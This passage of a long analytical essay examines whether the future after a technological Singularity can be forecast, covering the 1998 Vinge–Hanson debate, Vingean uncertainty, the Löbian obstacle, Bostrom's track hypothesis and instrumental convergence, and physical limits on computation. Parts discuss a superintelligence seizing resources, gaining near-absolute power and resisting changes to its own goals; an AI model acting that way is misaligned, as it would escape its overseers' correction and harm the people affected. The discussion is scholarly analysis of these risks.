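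So Bostrom's argument does not refute the thesis, but it does mean that anyone who holds it must give up beliefs about what follows the Singularity, and Vinge kept some of his. He hoped for a slow transition because it "would be ever so much safer". He wrote that a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two states with rival military programs, each convinced that whoever first achieves superintelligence wins for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology and take very big chances in the final hours. He thought this might be "a real extinction event". Anyone who believes this must also believe that humanity is more likely to survive some ways of entering the Singularity than others, which is a belief about the world afterwards.

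Bostrom thought forecasters could go further, because the values of those who build the first superintelligence might narrow the possible futures to a few "tracks".

### Which old rules would stay in force

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, quoted a passage in which Vinge says the Singularity will throw away "all the previous rules", perhaps in the blink of an eye. More was sure that human-level AI would come at some point, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly, and doubted even more that it would transform the world within days or weeks.

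More argued that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world drastically. It would mostly have to work at their slower pace, and even a very fast mind has to wait for the results of its experiments. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His evidence was that firms had used computers for decades before productivity gains became apparent, because they first had to redesign their processes.

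If he is right, much of what we know about prices, contracts and organisations would still help us forecast a world with superintelligence. But he assumes that the superintelligence needs us, and Vinge did not expect that to last. The science-fiction writer Gregory Benford had similarly argued that anyone who wants physical power will have to deal with the rest of humanity. Vinge answered that "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure. He also expected new technologies to be so superior, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. He remarked that arguments based on economic return would have to consider "just who (or what)" receives it. If machines ran companies that traded mainly with one another, those companies would still have to cover their costs, but the wishes of human customers would no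 longer constrain them.

Sandberg's own comment suggests a way to measure this dependence. As knowledge grows, a development project needs more kinds of specialist, so a group must reach some minimum size before it can keep developing technology indefinitely on its own. He guessed that this minimum lies between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. The constraints More describes apply while the machines fall short of that size. Once they exceed it, human cooperation becomes optional. Because software can be copied, the machines could reach that size much faster than a human population could.

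The passage that More quoted from Vinge's 1993 paper refers to "all the previous rules", but *Technological Singularity*, another version of the paper, has "all the human rules", which is easier to defend. Human rules include company law, but not the need to choose between uses of a scarce resource or the physical limits that Nielsen hoped would exclude some futures.

Nielsen suggested another way old rules might survive. Superintelligent machines might want to dominate a niche that people do not seriously occupy, much as humans and bacteria can both be considered the dominant form of life on Earth. People would then be as predictable within their own niche as they are now. Vinge found this plausible and speculated that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible.

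Even a slow transition could be hard to foresee. Computers spread through business over decades, and few people at the start knew what they would be used for. But slow change lets forecasters revise their views each year based on the previous one, so they never have to see very far ahead. More's reply therefore helps people living through a gradual transition more than it helps anyone trying to describe the outcome now.

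### Yudkowsky's demand for a model

By 11 September, Hanson was complaining that the list discussion kept breaking up into catalogues of possibilities. Yudkowsky, then one of the Singularity's keenest advocates, did not see the problem. He thought Vinge's ideas were correct but too abstract to check, and wrote that someone had to flesh them out with "a specific model using challengeable assumptions" before a debate could take place. His own model was a "seed AI", a program that can improve itself, though it may start far below human level.

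Hanson replied about an hour later that the idea had been for Vinge to flesh out and defend his own claims. If Vinge could not or would not, Hanson would be content with a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent what Vinge probably meant, and that people would spend more time working out Yudkowsky's concept than testing Vinge's. He had chosen one person's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people".

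Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was treating the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind. Yudkowsky regarded it as a real event that happens to a civilisation, which Vinge had noticed rather than invented. Yudkowsky accepted the risk of being specific. If the Singularity came about through improvements to human brains, his conclusions about seed AI would be irrelevant, however rational they had seemed.

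Hanson's approach was the right way to find out what Vinge claimed, and it produced a clearer statement. It could not establish what will happen, and for that Yudkowsky was right to ask for explicit assumptions, whoever supplied them. A week later Hanson examined a simple model from one of Yudkowsky's essays, in which computers take over the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of speed comes sooner than the last. On one reading, the doubling time should have shortened as the number of human minds grew. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without any matching change in the pace of hardware improvement. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration, not a technical argument. Even so, anyone could check Hanson's objection against the record, which had not been possible with Vinge's analogies.

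Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* began as a response to the exchange. It offers "educated guesses" about life after the Singularity, based on his particular seed AI, although he had listed unknowability among the features of his own concept of the Singularity.

A model can show that something is unpredictable, so asking for one does not beg the question against the event horizon thesis, which denies that any model will work. The equations used in weather forecasting show that small errors in today's measurements grow until a detailed forecast is worthless after about two weeks, though meteorologists can still say that July will be warmer than January. Defenders of the thesis could try to do the same for the Singularity by stating assumptions that imply forecasts of some particular thing must fail after a certain point, but nobody did so in 1998.

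### The version that survived

In his written replies, Vinge had already weakened his claim from "completely unknowable" to the comparative one that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He called this the "mild form" in his answer to Hanson and thought it still very credible. His intuition continued to favour the strong version, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, perhaps slowly. He added that he had found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

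He even described a superhuman that is fairly easy to imagine. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of the whole, and we depend on non-conscious processes for things such as creativity. A superhuman might have a self-aware part no deeper than ours that draws on far more complicated lower-level processes to make decisions. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We could perhaps follow the reasons it gave for its decisions, but we could not anticipate its hunches.

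On 7 September Hanson told the list that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found it hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" and granted that higher technologies might make radically different styles of cognition possible. From then on he treated the timing of the change as the central issue.

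Nine days later, on 15 September, Vinge sent the list his current ranking of scenarios by likelihood, with a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity second. In the hard takeoff he had in mind, superhuman intelligence would emerge from "fine-grained" distributed systems, made up of large numbers of small networked processes. Two scenarios tied for third: intelligence amplification, in which computers enhance human minds, and "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually form a single organism, probably with a very gentle takeoff. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference had said this last scenario happened centuries ago.

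The ranking is about how the transition might come, so even someone who thinks the world afterwards completely unknowable could have written it. Such a person could not have written the short essay from 1996 that Vinge attached to his replies, because in it he judges which future is more likely. He imagines a worldwide reasoning system of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, which merge for large problems and split up again for small ones. Competition in this world would be mostly a kind of sharing in which the losers continue to contribute, much as bacteria exchange genes across almost all their kinds and the knowledge of a failed company often survives it. Vinge called the scenario one "possible flavor of unknowability", and added a smiley, but he also argued that these comparisons will be much more appropriate to the post-human era than the fear that machines will treat us as we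 treat animals.

Vinge never gave up the animal comparison. On 19 September he wrote that the change would very likely be on the scale of the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. But by then he was using the comparison to explain why "singularity" suited the change better than "horizon". To him, "horizon" sounded like past technological changes, which human minds had been flexible enough to absorb.

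The comparative version of the thesis survived the exchange. It holds that progress driven by superhuman minds will be harder to understand and predict than progress driven by people. This is a substantial claim, because forecasters have always been able to assume that the people of the future will have roughly our abilities and many of our wants, and that assumption may fail after the Singularity. But it leaves open how much harder prediction becomes, and the difficulty need not be the same for every question. The absolute version survived only as an intuition. Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument for it, and he set it aside whenever he discussed arms races or the post-human world.

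## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

A beginner who plays chess against a world champion has little idea which moves the champion will make, but can be almost certain of losing. This is a counterexample to the assumption, in the argument from greater minds, that results are as hard to foresee as actions.

Yudkowsky and others call this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines it as being less confident of predicting a sufficiently intelligent agent's exact actions, but more confident of their final outcome. The idea contradicts the claim that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

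### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. As in Yampolskiy's proof, anyone who could predict all its moves could have played as well as it did, so its programmers, who were much weaker players, could not have predicted them all. But they knew it would try to win, because they had written the criterion it used to choose its moves.

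In his 2008 blog post *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a mere grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels of skill apart. He can only guess the best move he can find himself, so his guess would be the same whichever of them was about to move. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore affects only his prediction about the end of the game, where he puts more probability on a win for Kasparov than on a draw or a win for Mr. G. A win for Kasparov covers a vast number of final positions, but the prediction is still testable because a vast number of others would refute it.

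The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to rank players, turns a difference in skill into a prediction of this kind. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings can each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The ratio of the two players' expected scores is 10^(d/400), so every further 400 points multiplies it by ten. Now suppose that a spectator of modest strength watches a series of ever better players beat the same opponent. The better the player, the more often a move depends on something the spectator has missed. The spectator's guesses about the next move get worse while the forecast of the result gets better.

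The formula also shows that this confidence comes from the gap between the two players. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58 per game, which corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points. A spectator who knew of that lead in advance could not have confidently predicted the winner of any particular game. Similarly, if several superintelligences of roughly equal ability compete, we cannot use this method to predict which will prevail.

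Arbital uses an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue, to separate predicting moves from predicting results. On each turn, a forecaster assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves. If there are 20 legal moves and the forecaster has no idea which is best, each can have 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities. The forecaster therefore assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves on every turn, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. Yudkowsky had used the same device in *Expected Creative Surprises*, a post of 24 October 2008, where the probabilities came from his own guesses about Kasparov's moves.

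A surprising move should also shift the forecaster's expectations in opposite directions depending on the opponent. Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates that move above all the alternatives, so a move the forecaster thought unlikely is probably better than it looked, and the forecaster should expect to do worse than before. When RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, the random draw has usually landed on a bad one, so the forecaster should expect to win sooner. This matters for the objection that a model fails when a superintelligence does something not on the model's list of options. In chess, a strong opponent's unexpected move makes the forecast of the result more secure.

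A forecaster can assign two chess players the same probabilities for every move and still expect different results, even though the moves determine the result. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain why in the online supplement to their 2025 book, under the heading *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They use the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. The rules of chess determine what follows from every move, but no person can work through all the consequences. The belief that Stockfish has worked out more of them is information that a person's move-by-move probabilities do not contain. RandomBlue therefore plays only as well as the forecaster's knowledge of chess allows, though it would be a dangerous opponent if Kasparov supplied the probabilities.

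In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

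A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that there is nothing strange about this. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. All control systems work this way, because they adjust their actions to correct whatever would push the result off target. The objection is sound, and it makes the method more credible, because the method then needs no special theory of intelligence. It also suggests a test. If the result stays the same while the circumstances and the actions vary, something is probably steering towards that result. A pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, but a small barrier around the hole would stop it, whereas the driver would find a way round a closed road.

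### Trusting a successor

After the Singularity, the most capable systems may be many generations removed from anything people designed. A forecast based on the first system's goals then depends on whether each system can tell that its successor will pursue the same goals. Soares and Benja Fallenstein call a system's reasoning about its successor "Vingean reflection", in a paper of the same name that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. This reasoning has to be abstract, because the system cannot work out in detail what a smarter successor will do.

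The usual theory of rational choice, in which an agent weighs the possible consequences of each option by their probability, does not help. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the classical version assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. If such an agent had its successor's program, it would already know everything the successor was going to do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs. They thought it unlikely that real systems would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered this the best available model of abstract reasoning.

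Suppose a system takes an action only after proving, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It could reason as follows:

1. Whatever action the successor takes, it will first have proved in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Whatever the successor does will therefore be safe.

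This argument does not mention any particular action, so it would work however clever the successor was. The difficulty is step 2. Löb's theorem applies to any theory strong enough to reason about its own proofs. It states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. Let P be the statement that some action is safe. If T can prove step 2 for that action, it can also prove that the action is safe, even if the action is to release a deadly virus. A system that trusts its own proofs in this way could therefore prove that every action is safe, so its safety rule would not rule anything out. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

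The system could check each of the successor's proofs itself, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes that the system would then seem to need to predict the successor's specific action. It could instead give the successor a weaker theory that T can prove sound. But that successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker theory, and this cannot go on for ever.

Other designs use an endless series of theories in which each proves that the next is sound. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if such theories include standard arithmetic, they cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They hold only in enlarged number systems, which contain extra "numbers" greater than any ordinary one.

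This can lead a system to postpone a task forever. For example, a system might have to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will see to it, so it does not press the button today. Every successor reasons the same way. Each has a proof that someone will press the button at some step, but that step may be one of the extra numbers, which no real sequence of days ever reaches. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that in one formal model, naive approaches either allow this endless postponement or fail in another way.

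There are partial solutions. *Open Problems* lists constructions that avoid the postponement, although *Embedded Agency* notes that the results so far apply only to limited kinds of decision-maker, such as those that accept any option above a fixed threshold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent, and offers two that avoid the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The problem remains open, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) places it among the obstacles systems meet when they try to verify or safely delegate to more capable successors.

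These results limit what a system can prove about its successor. It may still have good evidence that its successor shares its goals, just as Deep Blue's programmers could reasonably expect it to win games without proof that it would. But small doubts accumulate over many generations, as in Clark's example of compounding errors, so a forecast about the hundredth system is much less secure than one about the second.

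### The track hypothesis

This method might predict much more than the winner of a game if the forecaster knows a superintelligence's values. Bostrom proposed this in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence and can influence its values, and that it would be very good at making the world conform to those values because its technology would be so advanced. A forecaster could therefore try to predict the world after the Singularity by working out which values the creators will have.

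Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. Each plausible value defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. A track is a course of events that, once begun, leads inexorably to one of these attractors. If the dominant value is pleasure, for example, matter throughout the colonised part of space will gradually form structures that produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom thought there might be a fairly small number of tracks, one for each value that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when someone creates the first superintelligence.

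He pointed out that such a forecast is limited, because it might be hard to compute which physical structures would contain the most pleasure, and even a person who knew the answer might have no idea what living in that world would be like. He also recognised that a serious mistake could give the superintelligence values its creators never intended. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

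Bostrom was also reasonably confident that, whichever track the world takes, a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spreads through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics limits the wave's speed, but whether it starts depends on the superintelligence's goals. Bostrom did not explain his reasons in the comment. A natural one is that more matter would let a superintelligence produce more of what it values, whether that is pleasure, knowledge or park benches. One that cared only about the Earth, or wanted to leave other planets untouched, might have no reason to expand.

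The track hypothesis depends heavily on the assumption that the creators succeed in passing on their values. Bostrom later put more weight on the possibility that they fail. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom's 2014 book includes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have any desires. An extremely intelligent system might want only to make paperclips or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. If the thesis is true, there are unlimited possible tracks, and a forecaster who does not know the system's goal has to look for something that most tracks share.

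### Means that serve almost any end

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012 and again in his book. The intermediate goals Bostrom lists are surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, can calculate more of them if it survives and has more computers.

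Arbital gives an example of how someone could recognise a means without knowing the end it serves. If we found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables in it, we could guess that the cables were there to carry electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

A forecaster can calculate the probability of a result by multiplying the probability of each possible goal by the probability of the result given that goal, then adding the products. Suppose an agent has one of three possible goals, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It would seize a power station with probability 0.9 if it had either of the first two goals, and 0.1 if it had the third. The total probability is 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.74, so the forecaster is more confident that the agent will seize the power station than that it has any particular goal. These numbers are invented, and critics of instrumental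 convergence doubt that the real ones are so favourable to prediction.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to a superintelligence from the claim that it would be rational for it to seek them. Bostrom conflates the two. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. A superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by first acquiring a lot of resources. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

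Gallow then tests the thesis with a mathematical model. He represents an agent's desires by a function that gives every possible world a number, higher the better the world satisfies those desires. He assumes that nobody knows the desires and treats them as randomly sampled. Every world has the same average value across samples, its value is as likely to be above that average by any given amount as below it, and knowing one world's value does not help predict another's. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected value.

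If the agent has only two options, neither is more likely to be the rational one. With three or more, Gallow concludes that such agents have a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is certain to lead to one world, while another could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The expected value of the uncertain act is an average of four random numbers, so it is less likely to be extreme. If the values follow a normal distribution, its spread is half as wide as that of the certain act. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst.

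The bias can be small. In his example with three acts, the agent's probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that an agent with n options has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of choosing any given one, which is 25 per cent for three options.

For decisions made in several stages, Gallow finds two further biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that leave more choices open later. The first confirms an item on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, because the agent does not know what it will choose once it is smarter. In an online comment on a draft, Gallow adds that two biases conflict for plans that seek power. There are more such plans, because early power opens up more later choices, but their results are less predictable.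 He says he has no idea which bias is stronger in a particular case. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's conclusions depend heavily on his assumption that how much an agent values one world carries no information about how much it values another, even if the two differ by only one paperclip. Most goals that people discuss are more regular. An agent that wants paperclips, mathematical proofs or healthy patients can usually get more of them with more energy, and it will usually value similar worlds similarly. Gallow leaves out such regularities to avoid projecting human desires onto an alien mind. That is reasonable if we know nothing about the agent's goals, but developers know how they trained it. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task might well be more likely to want to do that task than to have any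 of the countless other possible desires, but he sets this point aside for the sake of argument.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has at least some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. Without knowing an agent's final goals, a forecaster cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, a laboratory is more useful to an agent that wants to cure diseases, and an army to one that wants territory. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because controlling nearly everything makes almost any goal easier to achieve. It may therefore be a better guide to a superintelligence that could take over the world than to the weaker systems that come before it.

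*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem for arguments like Bostrom's, which depend on the claim that certain means "promote" an agent's goals and so need an account of what promoting a goal is. The paper examines accounts based on raising the goal's probability and accounts based on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous forms of convergence.

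Even the prediction that an agent will want to keep its goals, which Gallow's model supports, is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require this. Instrumental rationality tells an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. One reply, in the discussion of that paper, is that AI systems will plausibly judge all future states by their current values. Such an agent has a reason to prevent any change to its values, because its later self would bring about states that it now considers worse. According to the same reply, developers are likely to build systems like this, since humans roughly work this way and current AIs do to some extent. The disagreement is partly about what developers will build, so evidence about real systems could help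 settle it.

### What chess provides and the world does not

In chess, we know that both players want to win, the rules define a win, and Elo ratings measure skill from thousands of earlier games. A forecast about a superintelligence in the wider world may have no known goal, fixed contest or measure of skill to rely on.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. A superintelligence that acts in the world has no such boundary. It could change the rules of a contest or leave the contest. Even if we know its goal, we may not be able to say what success would look like, as Bostrom admitted when he discussed the structures that would contain the most pleasure.

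The measure of skill is just as important. Elo ratings come from past results, and nobody has a record of superintelligences reorganising economies or settling other planets. Skill at one kind of task is also an uncertain guide to skill at another. A forecaster also has to know that the goal is achievable, since even an excellent driver will miss a flight that leaves in five minutes from an airport an hour away.

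A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goal can try to infer it from the agent's past actions. If those actions all had one simple effect, that effect may be the goal, and similar effects are likely in future. But several goals may fit the same record. A neighbour who has driven to the airport every morning for a year may love aeroplanes or may work in the café beside it, and the two explanations lead to different predictions for the day the café closes. A superintelligence will have many options that earlier systems lacked, so its goals could suddenly lead to behaviour that nothing in the record suggested.

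An agent may also have no goal in any useful sense. Gallow asks why a system could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things, or anything else. The thermostat shows that prediction does not require desires, but it does require a result that stays the same when circumstances change. If a superintelligence produces no such result, its intelligence alone gives us no reason to expect one outcome over another. We would have to use statistics about its past behaviour, which are least reliable in new situations.

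The same problem arises if the world after the Singularity contains many agents with conflicting goals, since the outcome may be one that none of them wanted. Bostrom thought that economic rationality would still make some of their behaviour predictable. An economist can expect two neighbouring petrol stations to charge nearly the same price without knowing which will go out of business.

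## Limits that bind any intelligence

Limits set by physics and mathematics hold whatever a superintelligence wants and however it thinks. A forecaster who knows such a limit can rule out some futures without predicting the superintelligence's decisions. A forecast based on an agent's goals, by contrast, fails if the forecaster is wrong about the goals or if the agent has none.

### Nielsen's exclusions

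Nielsen recommended this method in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He was answering people who hold what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, that prediction is pointless because anything the laws of physics allow will become possible after the Singularity. He replied that even if everything allowed does become possible, we know rather little about what the laws allow, and people can work on that now.

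One of Nielsen's examples is special relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages back in time. Nobody has observed this, and there are theoretical reasons to reject it, so he thought faster-than-light communication was very probably impossible for machines as well as people. This supports some definite predictions. For example, the nearest star system is more than four light years away, so nobody on Earth, however intelligent, will send a question there and get an answer within eight years.

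Another example is the no-cloning theorem, proved in 1982, that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Because the equations of quantum mechanics are linear, a machine that correctly copies each of two different states will fail to copy a superposition of them. The two groups who found this used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen inferred that familiar theories may imply other limits nobody has worked out yet.

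Nielsen also drew on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, a computer must find the output of an enormous network of logic gates from a short description of it. The computer can work through the whole network, but a slightly longer description can specify a network twice the size. Nielsen wrote that no classical or quantum computer can solve this problem efficiently, so even modest cases are impossible in practice. It is a theorem that ordinary deterministic computers cannot solve it efficiently. Most specialists would expect the same of quantum computers, but nobody has proved it.

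Complexity also limits forecasters. Earlier that year, a contributor to the Extropians' list had argued that we could understand any superior mind, given enough time, partly because all universal computers can compute the same functions. Nielsen objected that different computers may need very different physical resources to do so. For instance, directly simulating a quantum computer with 300 quantum bits on an ordinary machine requires storing 2^300 numbers (about 2 × 10^90), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hanson asked whether this was the kind of incomprehensibility that mattered for the Singularity, and Nielsen said he did not think so. Forecasters can still know that a machine cannot send signals faster than light, even if they cannot simulate it.

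### One limit in numbers

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The Sun's whole output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, enough for about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

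This limit rules out trying every possible 256-bit encryption key. There are about 1.2 × 10^77 of them. Even a computer that erased only one bit per key and used the entire output of the Sun would need about 3 × 10^22 years to try them all, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

The figure depends on the temperature. At 30 K each erasure takes a tenth as much energy, so the Sun could power ten times as many. But the computer has to get rid of its heat, and a surface at 30 K radiates only a ten-thousandth as much per square metre as one at 300 K. A sphere radiating the Sun's whole output at 300 K would have a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 K the radius would be about 170 times that distance, far beyond Pluto.

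The figure also assumes irreversible computing, in which the machine discards information as it goes. Landauer's bound applies only to erasing bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, if it keeps enough information to run every step backwards. A quantum computer works this way between measurements, and with Grover's search algorithm it would need only about 2^128 steps to find the 256-bit key, which Landauer's bound does not rule out.

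A mathematical weakness in the cipher could make the search unnecessary. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories had results that would break some of today's cryptography. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), he did not know what the results were, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA, one of the most widely used systems. Whether or not he is right, a limit on one method of reaching a goal does not rule out reaching it by another.

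### Limits that nobody has proved

Some supposed limits are conjectures. In the problem 3-SAT, a computer must determine whether n switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three switches. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis about 25 years ago, and hundreds of studies rely on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

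In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years. If the results hold up, a forecaster who had counted it among the limits on superintelligence would have been wrong before any superintelligence existed. That would illustrate Deutsch's point that we cannot foresee what new knowledge will make possible.

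The practical effect may still be small. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of an algorithm whose running time grows as 2^√n. It would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 switches it would still need about 2^100 steps, or more than 10^30. The announced algorithms have different running times, and nobody has shown that they are faster in practice. Impagliazzo expects almost nobody to be affected immediately.

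New knowledge can also add limits. Newton's mechanics allowed any speed, but Einstein's theory, which replaced it, set a maximum. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP and VNP differ, which would mean that no reasonably small arithmetic circuit can compute certain easily defined algebraic expressions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI claimed the next day to have found the exact limit on how efficiently square tables of numbers can be multiplied. The number of steps for an n-by-n table would grow roughly as n^2.25, and no method in the same arithmetical model could do better as n increases.

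Anthropic's proof passed three independent checking programs, but there is no public record of a full check by human mathematicians. Eurasia Review notes that such a program can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. Neither company claims to have settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

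### What a future technology could at least do

A limit gives an upper bound on what anyone can achieve, and one can also argue for a lower bound. Researchers used both to find the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units, so the shortest could not be longer than that. By June researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so any improvement would save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one per cent. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

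Exploratory engineering, a method that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler developed, gives lower bounds on what future technology could do. The engineer designs a device that nobody can build yet and uses known physics to calculate what it would do. The design should be easy to analyse and have generous safety margins, even if a better one is possible. If the calculation is right, engineers with better tools will be able to do at least as well. The method does not predict whether or when anyone will build the device.

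Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had reasoned in much the same way about spaceflight in 1903. According to his rocket equation, a rocket's gain in speed is v ln(m₀/m₁), where v is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The fuelled rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but possible, especially if it drops empty stages. Tsiolkovsky could use the equation to show that spaceflight was possible, but not to predict that two rival superpowers would pay for it half a century later.

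Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a mechanical computer made of sliding molecular rods, which he calculated could carry out about 10^16 instructions per second per watt. He presented it as a design he could analyse, not as the best possible computer. Landauer's bound allows about 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per second per watt at 300 K. Since one instruction can erase many bits, an irreversible computer at that temperature could be at most about 35,000 times as efficient as Drexler's design, and the true limit is probably much lower.

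That would be a narrow range for a technology nobody has built, but the lower end is disputed. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the molecular machines needed to make such devices could not work as Drexler described. One working design is enough to establish a lower bound, but a single overlooked effect can ruin that design. An upper bound must hold for every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, so it usually has to rest on very general laws.

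### DeepMind's approach from below and above

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, applies both kinds of reasoning to machine intelligence. Google DeepMind published the study in June 2026 and later revised it. The study approaches superintelligence from below by extending present trends, such as a roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power, though a superintelligence may be very different from anything these trends suggest. It approaches superintelligence from above through AIXI, an ideal agent that co-author Marcus Hutter had defined mathematically years earlier.

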